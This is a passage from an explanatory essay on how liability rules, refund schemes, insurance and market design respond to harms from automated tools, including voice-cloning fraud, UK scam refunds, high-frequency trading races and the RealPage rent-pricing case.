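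The evidence on deaths is mixed. James Chelius compared states between 1900 and 1940 and found that deaths in machinery accidents fell after a state dropped fault-based law, but Fishback found that death rates in coal mining rose. The difference probably comes from who could prevent the accidents. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine. Mine owners bore more of the loss after the change, but they couldn't cheaply supervise miners who worked in small, scattered rooms underground, where a foreman might visit once a day. The company paid miners by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost earnings, and once his family could count on compensation, he had somewhat less reason to stop.

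Later evidence is more favourable. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that the American workplace death rate would have been about a third higher without workers' compensation. By then, insurers based each large firm's premiums closely on its own accident record, so a safer firm paid less.

### Limits on voice cloning

A criminal can now copy someone's voice from a few seconds of audio, phone that person's parents and ask for money. Mills expects AI to make fraud faster, cheaper and more persuasive by 2030. Britain's fraud statistics sort scams by type, such as romance or purchase scams, and don't show how many used AI.

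Some developers have limited access to their voice-cloning tools. In March 2024 OpenAI announced a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, but gave it only to a few partners because of the risk of misuse. The following month the start-up MyShell released a new version of OpenVoice, a cloning tool that anyone could download and use commercially, so criminals could still clone voices without OpenAI's model.

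An online voice-cloning service can ask for proof of consent, for example by having the speaker read out a sentence. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, tested six such services in 2025 and found that four required little more than ticking a box to confirm the right to clone the voice. A stronger check would deter casual abusers without much inconvenience to honest users, most of whom are cloning their own voice or an actor's, but a determined criminal could go to another service or download a tool.

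The United States also has a rule about how AI is used. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that automated calls with AI-generated voices fall under a 1991 law requiring the recipient's consent. This helps against companies that make nuisance calls under their own names, but criminals already committing fraud have little reason to obey it.

Limits on AI-written messages are even weaker because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a model often can't distinguish a fraudulent email from an honest one.

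### The British rule on refunding victims

Britain shifted losses from authorised push payment fraud onto the banks. In this type of fraud, a criminal tricks people into sending money from their own accounts. Banks had long treated the loss as the customer's because the customer authorised the payment. Under a voluntary code from 2019, many large banks agreed to refund victims who had taken reasonable care. Banks in the code refunded 68% of losses in 2023, compared with 17% for those outside it, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

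Since 7 October 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, though it can keep back £100. It then recovers half from the bank that received the money. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the regulator first proposed a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after the industry objected. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that contributed to the loss.

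The most important change was to make the receiving bank pay for losses, as it generally paid nothing under the voluntary code. Criminals need an account to collect the money, and often use one belonging to a "mule", who lends or sells access to it. The bank that holds the mule's account can check who opened it and notice when money arrives from strangers and leaves within minutes.

Sharing the loss also has a drawback. In the earlier example, a £30 precaution prevents £50 of losses, but if two banks split those losses equally, the bank that takes the precaution saves only £25, so it won't take it. Each bank will reliably pay only for precautions that prevent at least twice what they cost. Charging one bank the full loss would give that bank enough reason to act, but the other would again have no reason to look for mules. Banks that had already refunded most victims under the code also had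 less at stake in each outgoing scam, because they could now pass on half the refund.

The rule doesn't require anyone to show that AI was involved, identify the model, or find the criminal. The victim and the bank only need to know where the money went, which the payment system records. The rule therefore covers a scam that uses a voice cloned with a downloaded tool as easily as one that uses a human impersonator.

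It also lets banks choose defences that work however realistic the caller's voice is. One bank added a notice to its app that shows whether the bank is really on the phone to the customer. Together with new detection rules, the notice cut reported bank impersonation scams by more than 70%. Another bank spent £3.6 million on more and better-paid staff to talk to customers before risky payments. By 2025 it was detecting 53% of attempted fraud by value.

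### Refunds and losses before and after

Published refund rates differ because they leave out different claims. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a rate of 88% for the first 18 months, with £249.6 million refunded in the year to March 2026. That rate counts only claims that banks had accepted at least in part. Frontier Economics divided refunds by all confirmed scam losses, including some the rule doesn't cover, and found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The share rose more at firms outside the voluntary code, though they still refund less than half as much as the others.

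| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of losses refunded, all firms | 54% | 65% |
| Share refunded, firms in the voluntary code | 64% | 73% |
| Share refunded, other firms | 16% | 35% |
| Lost to scams per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Yearly losses on payments abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| Yearly losses on payments to crypto exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

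("Before" is mainly 2023 and "after" mainly 2025, though the exact periods vary.)

Frontier Economics estimates that losses fell by about 21% after the rule began, or £6.1 million a month (£73 million a year). UK Finance, the banks' trade body, acknowledges in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that victims are doing better but argues that refunds aren't stopping the fraud. Its figures, reported by Seers for Reuters, show losses rising 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million.

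The figures differ mainly because Frontier Economics dates a scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. If someone put money into a fake investment in early 2024 and discovered the scam in 2025, UK Finance counts it as a 2025 loss, although the payment came before the rule. The payment date is better for judging the rule's effect. However, to compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) objects that this misses many romance and investment scams, which it says are growing quickly. If criminals have moved towards scams that take longer to be reported, the estimate of £73 million is too high.

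Newer figures make the fall harder to believe. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to authorised fraud reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. By then the rule had been in force for at least 15 months, so fewer of the claims could have involved payments made before it. But that total, from UK Finance, includes payments abroad and by businesses, which the rule doesn't cover, and fraud might have risen faster without the rule. Frontier Economics notes that AI tools could have increased fraud over the period, but can't say by how much.

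All the firms faced the same criminals and the same technology, so comparing them helps isolate the rule's effect. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut the amount by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least changed much less, and some didn't improve at all. One would expect this if the rule worked, because the worst firms now had the most to lose. But firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway, so some of the difference may be chance.

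Criminals also moved to payments outside the rule. Losses on payments abroad nearly tripled, and scams between two accounts at the same bank rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025. Most of the growth in crypto losses came before the rule took effect, and those losses have fallen slightly since. Nobody knows how much of this growth the rule caused.

The total that banks refund hardly changed, because they refund a larger share of a smaller loss. Their other costs, mainly for detecting fraud and handling claims, rose by an estimated £44–56 million a year, less than the £73 million fall in fraud. But if the whole £39 million rise in scams on payments abroad was fraud that the rule displaced, the net fall was £34 million, and the rule cost banks more than the fraud it prevented. Even then, victims got more of their money back, which was one of the rule's two aims.

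### Whether victims take less care

The banks' main objection is that customers who expect a refund will stop checking. One bank told Frontier Economics that someone buying expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace no longer has a reason to check the seller. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and it also arises in the example of the coal miner's roof.

There is little sign so far that the reimbursement rule has made customers less careful. In a survey in January 2025, only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and about half of victims hadn't tried to get their money back. Repeat claims have increased, but they were already increasing before the rule took effect in October 2024. Banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had been too careless, though some banks say the test for carelessness is too hard to apply.

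Moral hazard would probably appear first in purchase scams, since the sums are small and a check takes a minute. Payments in these scams have risen by more than 10% since the rule began. Customers may have become careless, or criminals may have turned to small payments because banks now examine large ones. False claims are another possibility. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but firms outside the voluntary code accounted for the whole increase, and confirmed cases make up only 0.5% of claims by value.

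Moral hazard seems unlikely to matter much for large scams. A woman who believes she is sending money to her fiancé isn't relying on a refund, because she doesn't think she is being scammed. Bank staff sometimes spend hours on the phone with such customers without convincing them otherwise, and deducting £100 from a refund won't convince them either.

Banks have a better argument when they say someone else could prevent many scams more cheaply. Most scams begin on social media, on other websites or by phone, and a platform can remove a fake advert before thousands of people see it. The consumer group Which? usually disagrees with the banks over refunds but also blames platforms such as Meta. By Calabresi's test, a platform that profits from adverts and can check who bought them should bear part of the loss.

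Some other governments have begun to move in that direction. Under a Singapore framework from December 2024, a bank that breached set duties pays for certain phishing losses. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed that platforms should repay banks for refunds to defrauded customers if the platforms left fraudulent content up after being told about it.

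The British rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and charities. It would not have helped the engineering firm Arup, whose employee in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million in 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. A large company can at least require a second employee to confirm such a payment.

### Suing the developer in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive changes what victims can claim from companies that make AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the old directive, from 1985, courts weren't sure whether software counted as a product. The new one covers software, including AI systems. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

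Proving a defect in an AI model could still take experts and access to the company's records. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume that the model was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

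The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who loses £5,000 to a voice-cloning scam can't use it to claim against the tool's developer. It doesn't cover discrimination either, such as an unfair refusal of a loan. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is also exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

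A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have filled part of this gap by making it easier to bring fault-based claims under national law, including some for financial losses and discrimination. In certain cases, a court could have presumed that a company's failure to meet its legal duties had caused the AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses had complained that the proposal would add to the AI Act's requirements. Without the directive, victims of these harms depend on the laws of the 27 member states, which differ on who has to prove what.

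### Insurers as regulators of AI

Developers and companies that use AI will usually want insurance against such claims, so insurers could end up deciding how much care these firms take. Suppose the law requires the firm with £400 to insure the full £1,000. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the £30 precaution, it can charge about £50 with the precaution and £100 without it. The firm then saves £50 on its premium by spending £30, so it takes care, which it didn't do under liability alone. But if the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the firm has no financial reason to take care. Even a richer firm that would have taken care without insurance would stop once insured.

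In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurance reduces harm overall, which he calls a net regulatory effect. Insurers have the most room to improve safety where firms couldn't pay for the harm they cause, companies race each other, or founders are overconfident. But insurers must also make the effort to inspect clients and reward care, and they sometimes don't. Critics cite insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or settled for superficial compliance checks.

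Many insurers are trying to stop covering AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude these losses from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers applied for such exclusions in 2026. Specialist AI policies mostly limit cover to $25–50 million. OpenAI reportedly has cover of about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

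CSIS blames this mainly on missing information. Insurers can't see which models a client runs, what it uses them for or whether it has safety controls. Exclusions may slow the use of AI, but they do little to make it safer, because an insurer that doesn't cover AI losses has no reason to inspect a client's AI systems. A small company might go without AI, or use it uninsured and go bankrupt if something goes wrong, leaving its victims without compensation.

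Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are more hopeful and think insurance cover in the billions is possible by 2030. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI systems change too quickly for this to work. They propose that insurers instead test a client's system directly and base the premium on the results. As a precedent, they cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers helped to found in 1894 to test electrical equipment when electricity was new. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the precedent is a good one.

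Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still have no reliable way to verify clients' security. AI losses are also more likely than house fires to happen at the same time, because three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A flaw in one model could cause losses at thousands of clients on the same day, and an insurer couldn't rely on unaffected clients' premiums to pay for them.

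### Losses nobody can pay for or trace

Liability is least effective at preventing the largest harms. No company could pay for the damage from another pandemic like Covid-19. Even a rich developer that might contribute to a deliberate pandemic is in the same position as the firm with £400. It can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount, though its executives may care about that harm for other reasons.

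One response, proposed by Trout, is to require a few leading developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual insurer that they own together. Members of the mutual would have a reason to watch each other, since all would pay for one member's disaster. CSIS wants the government to backstop the largest losses, as it does for American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear operator buys private insurance and all of them share a further layer, for a total of about $16 billion, which is also the limit of their liability. A cap on liability weakens the incentive to take care, just as a lack of assets does. In the example, a rich firm whose liability stops at £400 saves only £20 by taking care. The nuclear industry therefore also has a safety regulator that can inspect plants and shut them down.

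The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have been disastrous. The damages would reflect the disaster that didn't happen, and the developer would pay them before a catastrophe, while it still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts can't agree on, and some dangerous systems may not cause a small accident first.

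Harms that victims can't trace are a separate problem, even when they are small. The victim of a cloned voice rarely knows which tool the caller used, and a recording of the call may not reveal it. American courts have sometimes let victims recover without proving which company's product harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't identify the manufacturer, so California's highest court let them recover from each company according to its share of the market. That was reasonable because all the companies had sold essentially the same drug. Cloning tools differ greatly in their safeguards, so the same approach would make a careful company pay for scams committed with a careless company's tool, and it would collect nothing from the anonymous developer of a free one.

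Many harms are also too small or too widely spread for individual victims to sue over. A person who loses £20 to a fake shop won't hire a lawyer, though a regulator or a class action can sometimes combine thousands of such claims. When an accurate prediction raises someone's insurance premium, there may be no wrongdoer to sue.

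## Speed in financial trading and the rules of the exchange

A liability rule works only if someone can be held responsible, but investors also lose money, usually less than a penny a share, to trading firms that break no law. High-frequency trading firms use computers to place and cancel orders within millionths of a second. They earn money partly by reacting to public news slightly before anyone else. A government that wants to stop this can restrict the fast traders or change how the exchange handles everyone's orders.

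### How continuous trading rewards being first

Most stock exchanges trade continuously. Traders send orders to buy or sell a number of shares at a given price, and the exchange keeps a list of the orders it can't match yet. A new order trades against the best price on the list, and if two listed orders have the same price, the older one goes first. The exchange's computer handles the messages for each stock one at a time, in the order they arrive.

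Many of the listed orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Market makers earn their income from the gap between the two prices, called the spread, which other investors pay.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that these rules reward speed even when everybody learns the news at the same time. Suppose five equally fast firms follow a stock, and one of them is offering to sell 1,000 shares. A related price jumps in Chicago, and all five firms know at once that the stock is now worth $0.05 more than the offer. The quoting firm sends a message to cancel, while the other four send orders to buy. Each of the five messages is equally likely to arrive first, so the quoting firm has a 4/5 chance of selling before it can cancel and losing 1,000 × $0.05 = $50, which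 makes its expected loss $40. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

The quoting firm recovers the money by widening its spread. It has to make more than $40, because it could have chosen to be a sniper instead. Each sniper has a 1/5 chance of winning $50, which is worth $10 on average, so quoting has to earn $10 on top of the $40. The firm therefore needs $50 from ordinary investors for every jump of this kind. If they trade 20,000 shares with it between jumps, they pay an extra quarter of a cent per share.

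More competition between fast firms doesn't reduce that bill.

| Fast firms | Chance the quoting firm is too late | Its expected loss | Expected gain of each sniper | What investors pay per jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| 5 | 4/5 | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| 10 | 9/10 | $45 | $5 | $50 |

Faster computers don't reduce it either. If all five firms cut their reaction time from a thousandth of a second to a millionth, the quoting firm still loses the race four times in five. Yet every firm has to buy the new equipment, because a firm that didn't would lose nearly every race. Each firm will spend up to the $10 it expects from a jump, so much of what investors pay goes to cables, radio towers and engineers. Around 2010 one company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a signal's round trip by about three thousandths of a second.

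Budish, Cramton and Shim found the same pattern in trades that profit from price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same index. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and seven thousandths by 2011, but the profit on each hardly changed.

### An auction every tenth of a second

Their remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. If there are too many orders at that price, it divides the available shares in proportion to the size of the orders. Arriving earlier in the interval gives an order no advantage.

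In the example, the quoting firm usually has time to cancel its old offer before the auction. If it is slower than the snipers by a ten-thousandth of a second, they can catch it only when the news arrives in one particular ten-thousandth of a second before the auction, which happens once in every 1,000 jumps. Even then, the snipers have to outbid one another until the price is close to the stock's new value, so the quoting firm sells its shares for roughly what they are worth. In continuous trading, the first sniper to arrive pays the old price before the others can bid.

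Traders can still profit from better information under batch auctions. If one firm uses an AI model to correctly interpret a company's announcement while everyone else misreads it, that firm can still buy cheaply in the next auction. The reform only removes the reward for reacting first to news that everyone has understood, whatever software traders use.

Auctions also have drawbacks. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that prices go stale if the interval between auctions is too long, and some sniping survives if it is too short. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that traders have to wait and can't be sure their orders will go through. Dividing shares in proportion to order size gives traders a reason to ask for more than they want.

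### Counting the races in London

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so researchers could not see who had tried to buy a share and just missed it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used data that Britain's financial regulator had obtained from the London Stock Exchange by legal request. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange, covering the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They define a race as at least two traders trying to take or cancel orders at the same price at almost the same moment, with some succeeding and others failing.

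The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Winners typically beat the next trader by five to ten millionths of a second. Races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. Those six took about 80% of the shares traded in races but supplied only 42% of them, so on balance they were sniping everybody else.

The average race was worth about £2. Over a year, these small wins came to about £60 million in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the yearly total for stock markets worldwide at about $5 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. In the London data, race profits equalled 42p for every £10,000 traded. That hardly matters to a household with a pension, but a fund that trades £10 billion of shares a year would lose about £420,000 at that rate.

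They calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. The calculation assumes that market makers would pass on all the savings and that the new rules would add no costs. The worldwide figure also assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015.

### Taxes and licences for fast traders

Italy and Germany restricted fast traders in 2013. Italy introduced a 0.02% tax on orders that a computer changes or cancels within half a second. The tax applies once a trader does this to more than 60% of its orders in a day. Cancelling an order for 1,000 shares at €50 each could cost €10.

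A tax on cancelled orders falls mainly on quoting firms rather than snipers. A quoting firm has to cancel outdated quotes before a sniper trades against them, while a sniper wants its order to go through and has much less need to cancel. Italy exempted market making from its tax, which avoids most of the damage but also leaves little for it to tax. The tax's effect on trading costs is hard to isolate because Italy began taxing ordinary share purchases in the same year.

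Similar charges elsewhere are a better guide to what to expect, and none of them made trading noticeably cheaper. In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging trading firms for each message they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that message traffic fell by about 30%, while the spread rose by about 9%. In the same month, Milan's own exchange introduced a fee on traders with many orders per trade, and Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that trading became more expensive there too. Oslo's exchange introduced a fee that exempted orders useful to other traders, such as those offering a better price. Researchers found that it had little effect on trading costs, so a well-designed charge can apparently avoid harming investors.

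Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act requires fast traders to hold a licence from the financial regulator, keep controls on their software and label algorithmic orders. It also requires exchanges to charge for excessive messages. The European Union extended similar duties to all its members in 2018. These rules address a different danger, faulty software. In August 2012 a software error caused the American firm Knight Capital to lose more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Compulsory checks might prevent a similar loss.

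A licence doesn't affect the race, though. Five licensed firms have the same odds as five unlicensed ones, and investors still pay $50 per jump. If the cost of compliance drives some firms out, the remaining firms each win more often. Economists have trouble measuring the German law's effect on spreads because it changed several rules for the whole market at about the same time.

### Speed bumps

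An exchange can also delay messages while keeping trading continuous. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, mostly by sending them through a coil of optical fibre. Delaying everybody equally doesn't help the quoting firm in the example, since its cancellation has to wait as long as the snipers' orders. The delay does help traders who let the exchange update the prices of their orders. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without this delay, so it can adjust those orders before a sniper reaches them.

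A one-sided speed bump protects market makers more directly. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began imposing a delay of one to three thousandths of a second on orders that take up an existing offer, while letting market makers cancel their offers at once. But market makers can also use the delay against ordinary investors. If a pension fund starts buying on several exchanges, a market maker on Alpha can see the purchases elsewhere and withdraw its offer before the fund's order arrives.

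Researchers disagree about how much the change mattered. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that it increased costs for the market as a whole, but economists at the Bank of Canada found no evidence of a market-wide effect. Neither study found the general fall in costs one would hope for from a reform.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best test of batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, one of the 20 largest in the world. It matched orders in an auction every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched all its stocks to continuous trading. If Budish, Cramton and Shim are right, sniping should have increased and spreads widened after the switch.

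Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) found roughly that in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*. They compared the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks with similar stocks in South Korea, to allow for the pandemic. They measured sniping by how far the price moved against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. This cost rose by 36.4%, but the total cost of trading rose by only 5.1% because the rest of the spread, which covers market makers' other costs and their profits, shrank by 10.9%. It shrank possibly because market makers could now sell unwanted shares immediately instead of waiting for the next auction.

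Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion, that continuous trading saved investors between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year (about US$20–45 million). Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest high-frequency market makers, so it has a direct interest in continuous trading.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
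| Period | Three months before and three after, leaving out February to April 2020 | One year before and one year after |
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1% | Down slightly |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled across the five best prices |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the effect is calculated. Trading volume grew by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, and Citadel Securities subtracts the two to get 15%. But if volume in Taiwan would otherwise have grown by 80%, it ended up 1.95 ÷ 1.80 times as high as it would have been, an increase of about 8%, which is not far from the result of the Korean comparison. The same correction reduces the estimated fall in volatility from 18% to about 16%.

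The disagreement about costs is harder to resolve, because an auction has no quoted spread to compare with the later one. Citadel Securities used how much prices moved over two minutes as a substitute, but prices can move less for many reasons unrelated to trading costs. Indriawan and colleagues inferred a spread from the orders left unmatched after each auction, which is closer to what an investor would have paid but still an approximation.

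Neither comparison market is ideal. South Korea banned short selling (selling borrowed shares) in March 2020, which may have affected trading costs there. Hong Kong had no such ban, but the comparison with it covers a full year on either side of the switch, which leaves more time for unrelated changes. Taiwan also introduced new types of order along with continuous trading, so no study can attribute the whole effect to the end of the auctions.

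The increase in sniping is the best supported of these results. It fits the theory, it was largest in the most heavily traded stocks, and it is similar in size to the share of such costs that Aquilina and colleagues traced to races in London. The 5.1% rise in total costs is less certain. A 36.4% rise in one part and a 10.9% fall in the other would roughly cancel out if applied to the average costs before the switch. Indriawan and colleagues also found no change in total costs for the least-traded third of stocks.

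According to Chicago Booth Review's *A Market without HFT?* (2023), Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang found that continuous trading increased the profits of fast investors and the losses of individuals trading shares in small and medium-sized companies. Yet the prices of those shares reflected information better and rose more than expected. The researchers conclude that continuous trading is the better system despite the races, though the individuals who lost more to snipers may disagree.

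Taiwan's auctions also lasted five seconds, 50 times as long as auctions of a tenth of a second. A market maker that has just bought shares takes a much bigger risk if it can't sell them for that long. Earlier changes suggest that the length mattered. The exchange shortened the interval in steps from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market generally improved. Some of the benefits of continuous trading may therefore have come from ending the five-second wait, which much shorter auctions would also have done. No exchange of Taiwan's size has yet run its main market on auctions that short.

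### Why exchanges keep the race going

Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim explain in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* why established exchanges don't try to end races, even though an exchange that did should be able to attract business from its rivals if races cost investors billions of dollars a year. American exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they earn only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade. They make much more from selling speed, by renting out space next to their computers and charging for fast data feeds. Traders pay for these because each exchange is the only seller of fast access to itself.

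As an illustration, suppose each of two exchanges earns $100 million a year, mostly from selling speed. If one switches to auctions, it wins customers from the other and earns $150 million in the first year. The other then copies the design, neither can sell speed any more, and competition on fees leaves each with $20 million a year. Over three years, the exchange that switched first earns $190 million, compared with $300 million if neither had switched. A new exchange has no speed business to lose, but larger rivals may copy it before it recovers its costs. Budish, Lee and Shim therefore suggest that a regulator could bar other exchanges from copying the design for a period after the first one adopts it.

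Trading volume gives exchanges another reason to prefer continuous trading, since they collect the same fee on a sniper's trade as on an investor's. In Taiwan, volume rose by 5.8% in the comparison with Korea even though trading became more expensive, probably because snipers' trades more than replaced those of investors deterred by the cost.

Fast traders defend the current rules too. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the exchange IEX offer an order that moves to a less exposed price when its formula predicts the market is about to move. Citadel Securities sued to overturn the approval and lost in 2022. In 2025 the SEC also approved an IEX options exchange with a speed bump, which Citadel Securities had opposed. But the SEC has also ruled against reformers, rejecting a one-sided speed bump proposed by another exchange, Cboe EDGA, in 2020.

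In Europe, exchanges such as Cboe Europe run auctions alongside the continuous market, and traders choose between the two. The auctions grew quickly after January 2018, when the EU limited trading in dark pools, venues that don't show orders before they trade. Some of the growth therefore came from investors who wanted to hide large orders and may not have cared much about snipers. Zeyu Zhang and Gbenga Ibikunle linked the rise of the auctions to lower sniping costs for slower traders, but found that the dark-pool restrictions made trading harder and prices less efficient.

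The shift is continuing. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, reported in April that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, while frequent batch auctions, closing auctions and direct trading with banks and trading firms grew. The investors' group Better Finance (2026), citing the regulator's figures, reports that continuous trading on the main exchanges fell from about 35% of turnover to 27%.

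ESMA has asked for views on whether the rules should change. It has also withdrawn its guidance that the auctions must follow the EU's minimum price steps, which may let bidders compete in smaller price steps. Investors can now avoid many of the races by choosing an auction, as long as enough others choose the same one. Investors who need to trade at once still have to use the continuous market, where market makers still have to charge them for the risk of being sniped.

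## Pricing software and competition between sellers

Many landlords, petrol stations and online shops now leave much of their pricing to software, which can weaken competition in two ways. Competing sellers may send private data to the same vendor, whose program then recommends a price to each of them. Alternatively, each seller may run its own program, which tracks rivals' public prices and learns that undercutting them is unprofitable.

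Sellers who agree to fix prices break the law in most countries, and sharing data through a vendor can be evidence of an agreement. But it is usually legal for a seller to look at a rival's price and decide alone not to undercut it. When this keeps prices above the competitive level, economists call it tacit collusion.

### A shared vendor for competing landlords

RealPage, a software company in Texas, sells programs that recommend a rent for each flat in a building. Renters sued, alleging that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their leases, prices and occupancy, which it used to recommend rents to competing landlords. The US Department of Justice made similar claims when it sued in 2024.

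Private data are valuable here because advertised rents can hide discounts. Suppose two neighbouring landlords both advertise flats at $2,000 a month, but one quietly gives new tenants a free month, which lowers their average rent over a year to $1,833 a month. The other landlord sees only the advertised $2,000 and may lose tenants for months before working out why. If both landlords' lease data go into one program, its recommendations can reflect the discount within days. The first landlord then gains few tenants by offering the discount and has less reason to offer one.

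RealPage denies fixing rents. It says landlords "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject" a recommendation and that its software also recommends lower rents, according to *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm Patterson Belknap. Former employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations, but RealPage has put the figure for new leases below half.

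### What the software cost renters

In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost renters in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023, which implies about 4.5 million homes. The estimate depends on the assumptions of an economic model that compares rents with and without coordination.

RealPage and its defenders argue that the software mainly helps landlords respond to demand, and that high rents come from a shortage of housing. Good evidence supports the first claim. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 and found that landlords using pricing software raised rents more than others in booms and cut them more in slumps. Such cuts can help both landlords and tenants. A landlord who holds out for $2,000 a month and leaves an apartment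 empty for two months loses $4,000, while cutting the rent to $1,900 costs only $1,200 over a year and gives somebody a cheaper home.

But Calder-Wang and Kim also found that the rents looked more like those of landlords maximising their joint profit than those of landlords competing with each other. They put the resulting increase at about $25 a month for some 4.2 million homes, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. That is about a third of the White House figure, but still a large transfer from tenants to landlords. The software could well have both filled empty flats faster and weakened competition.

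### The federal settlement and the payments

The Department of Justice and RealPage agreed on a settlement in November 2025, subject to court approval. Albertson, Ensign and colleagues explain in *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* that the agreement has separate rules for running and training the software. When the software recommends a rent, it may use only the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage may still train its models on competitors' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. New models may not break those data down below the national level, though three existing models can keep using state and regional variables.

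The settlement also requires RealPage's software to let landlords override automatic acceptance of recommendations, and the software can't make it easier to raise a rent than to lower it. A court-approved monitor would check that the company complies.

Under these terms, the software keeps most of its legitimate value, since a landlord can still respond to its own vacancies and to advertised rents nearby. Some of the risk also remains, because many landlords in a city can still take advice from one vendor whose models use the same public rents, so their prices may continue to move together.

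Renters' lawsuits produced much more money than the states' cases have so far. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026. The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025, and the settling companies deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The fund averages $80 for each of 4.5 million homes before legal fees, a little more than one month of the White House's estimated overcharge. The first 26 groups of landlords to settle also agreed to stop giving RealPage private data for use in competitors' recommendations, which may matter more to future tenants than the money.

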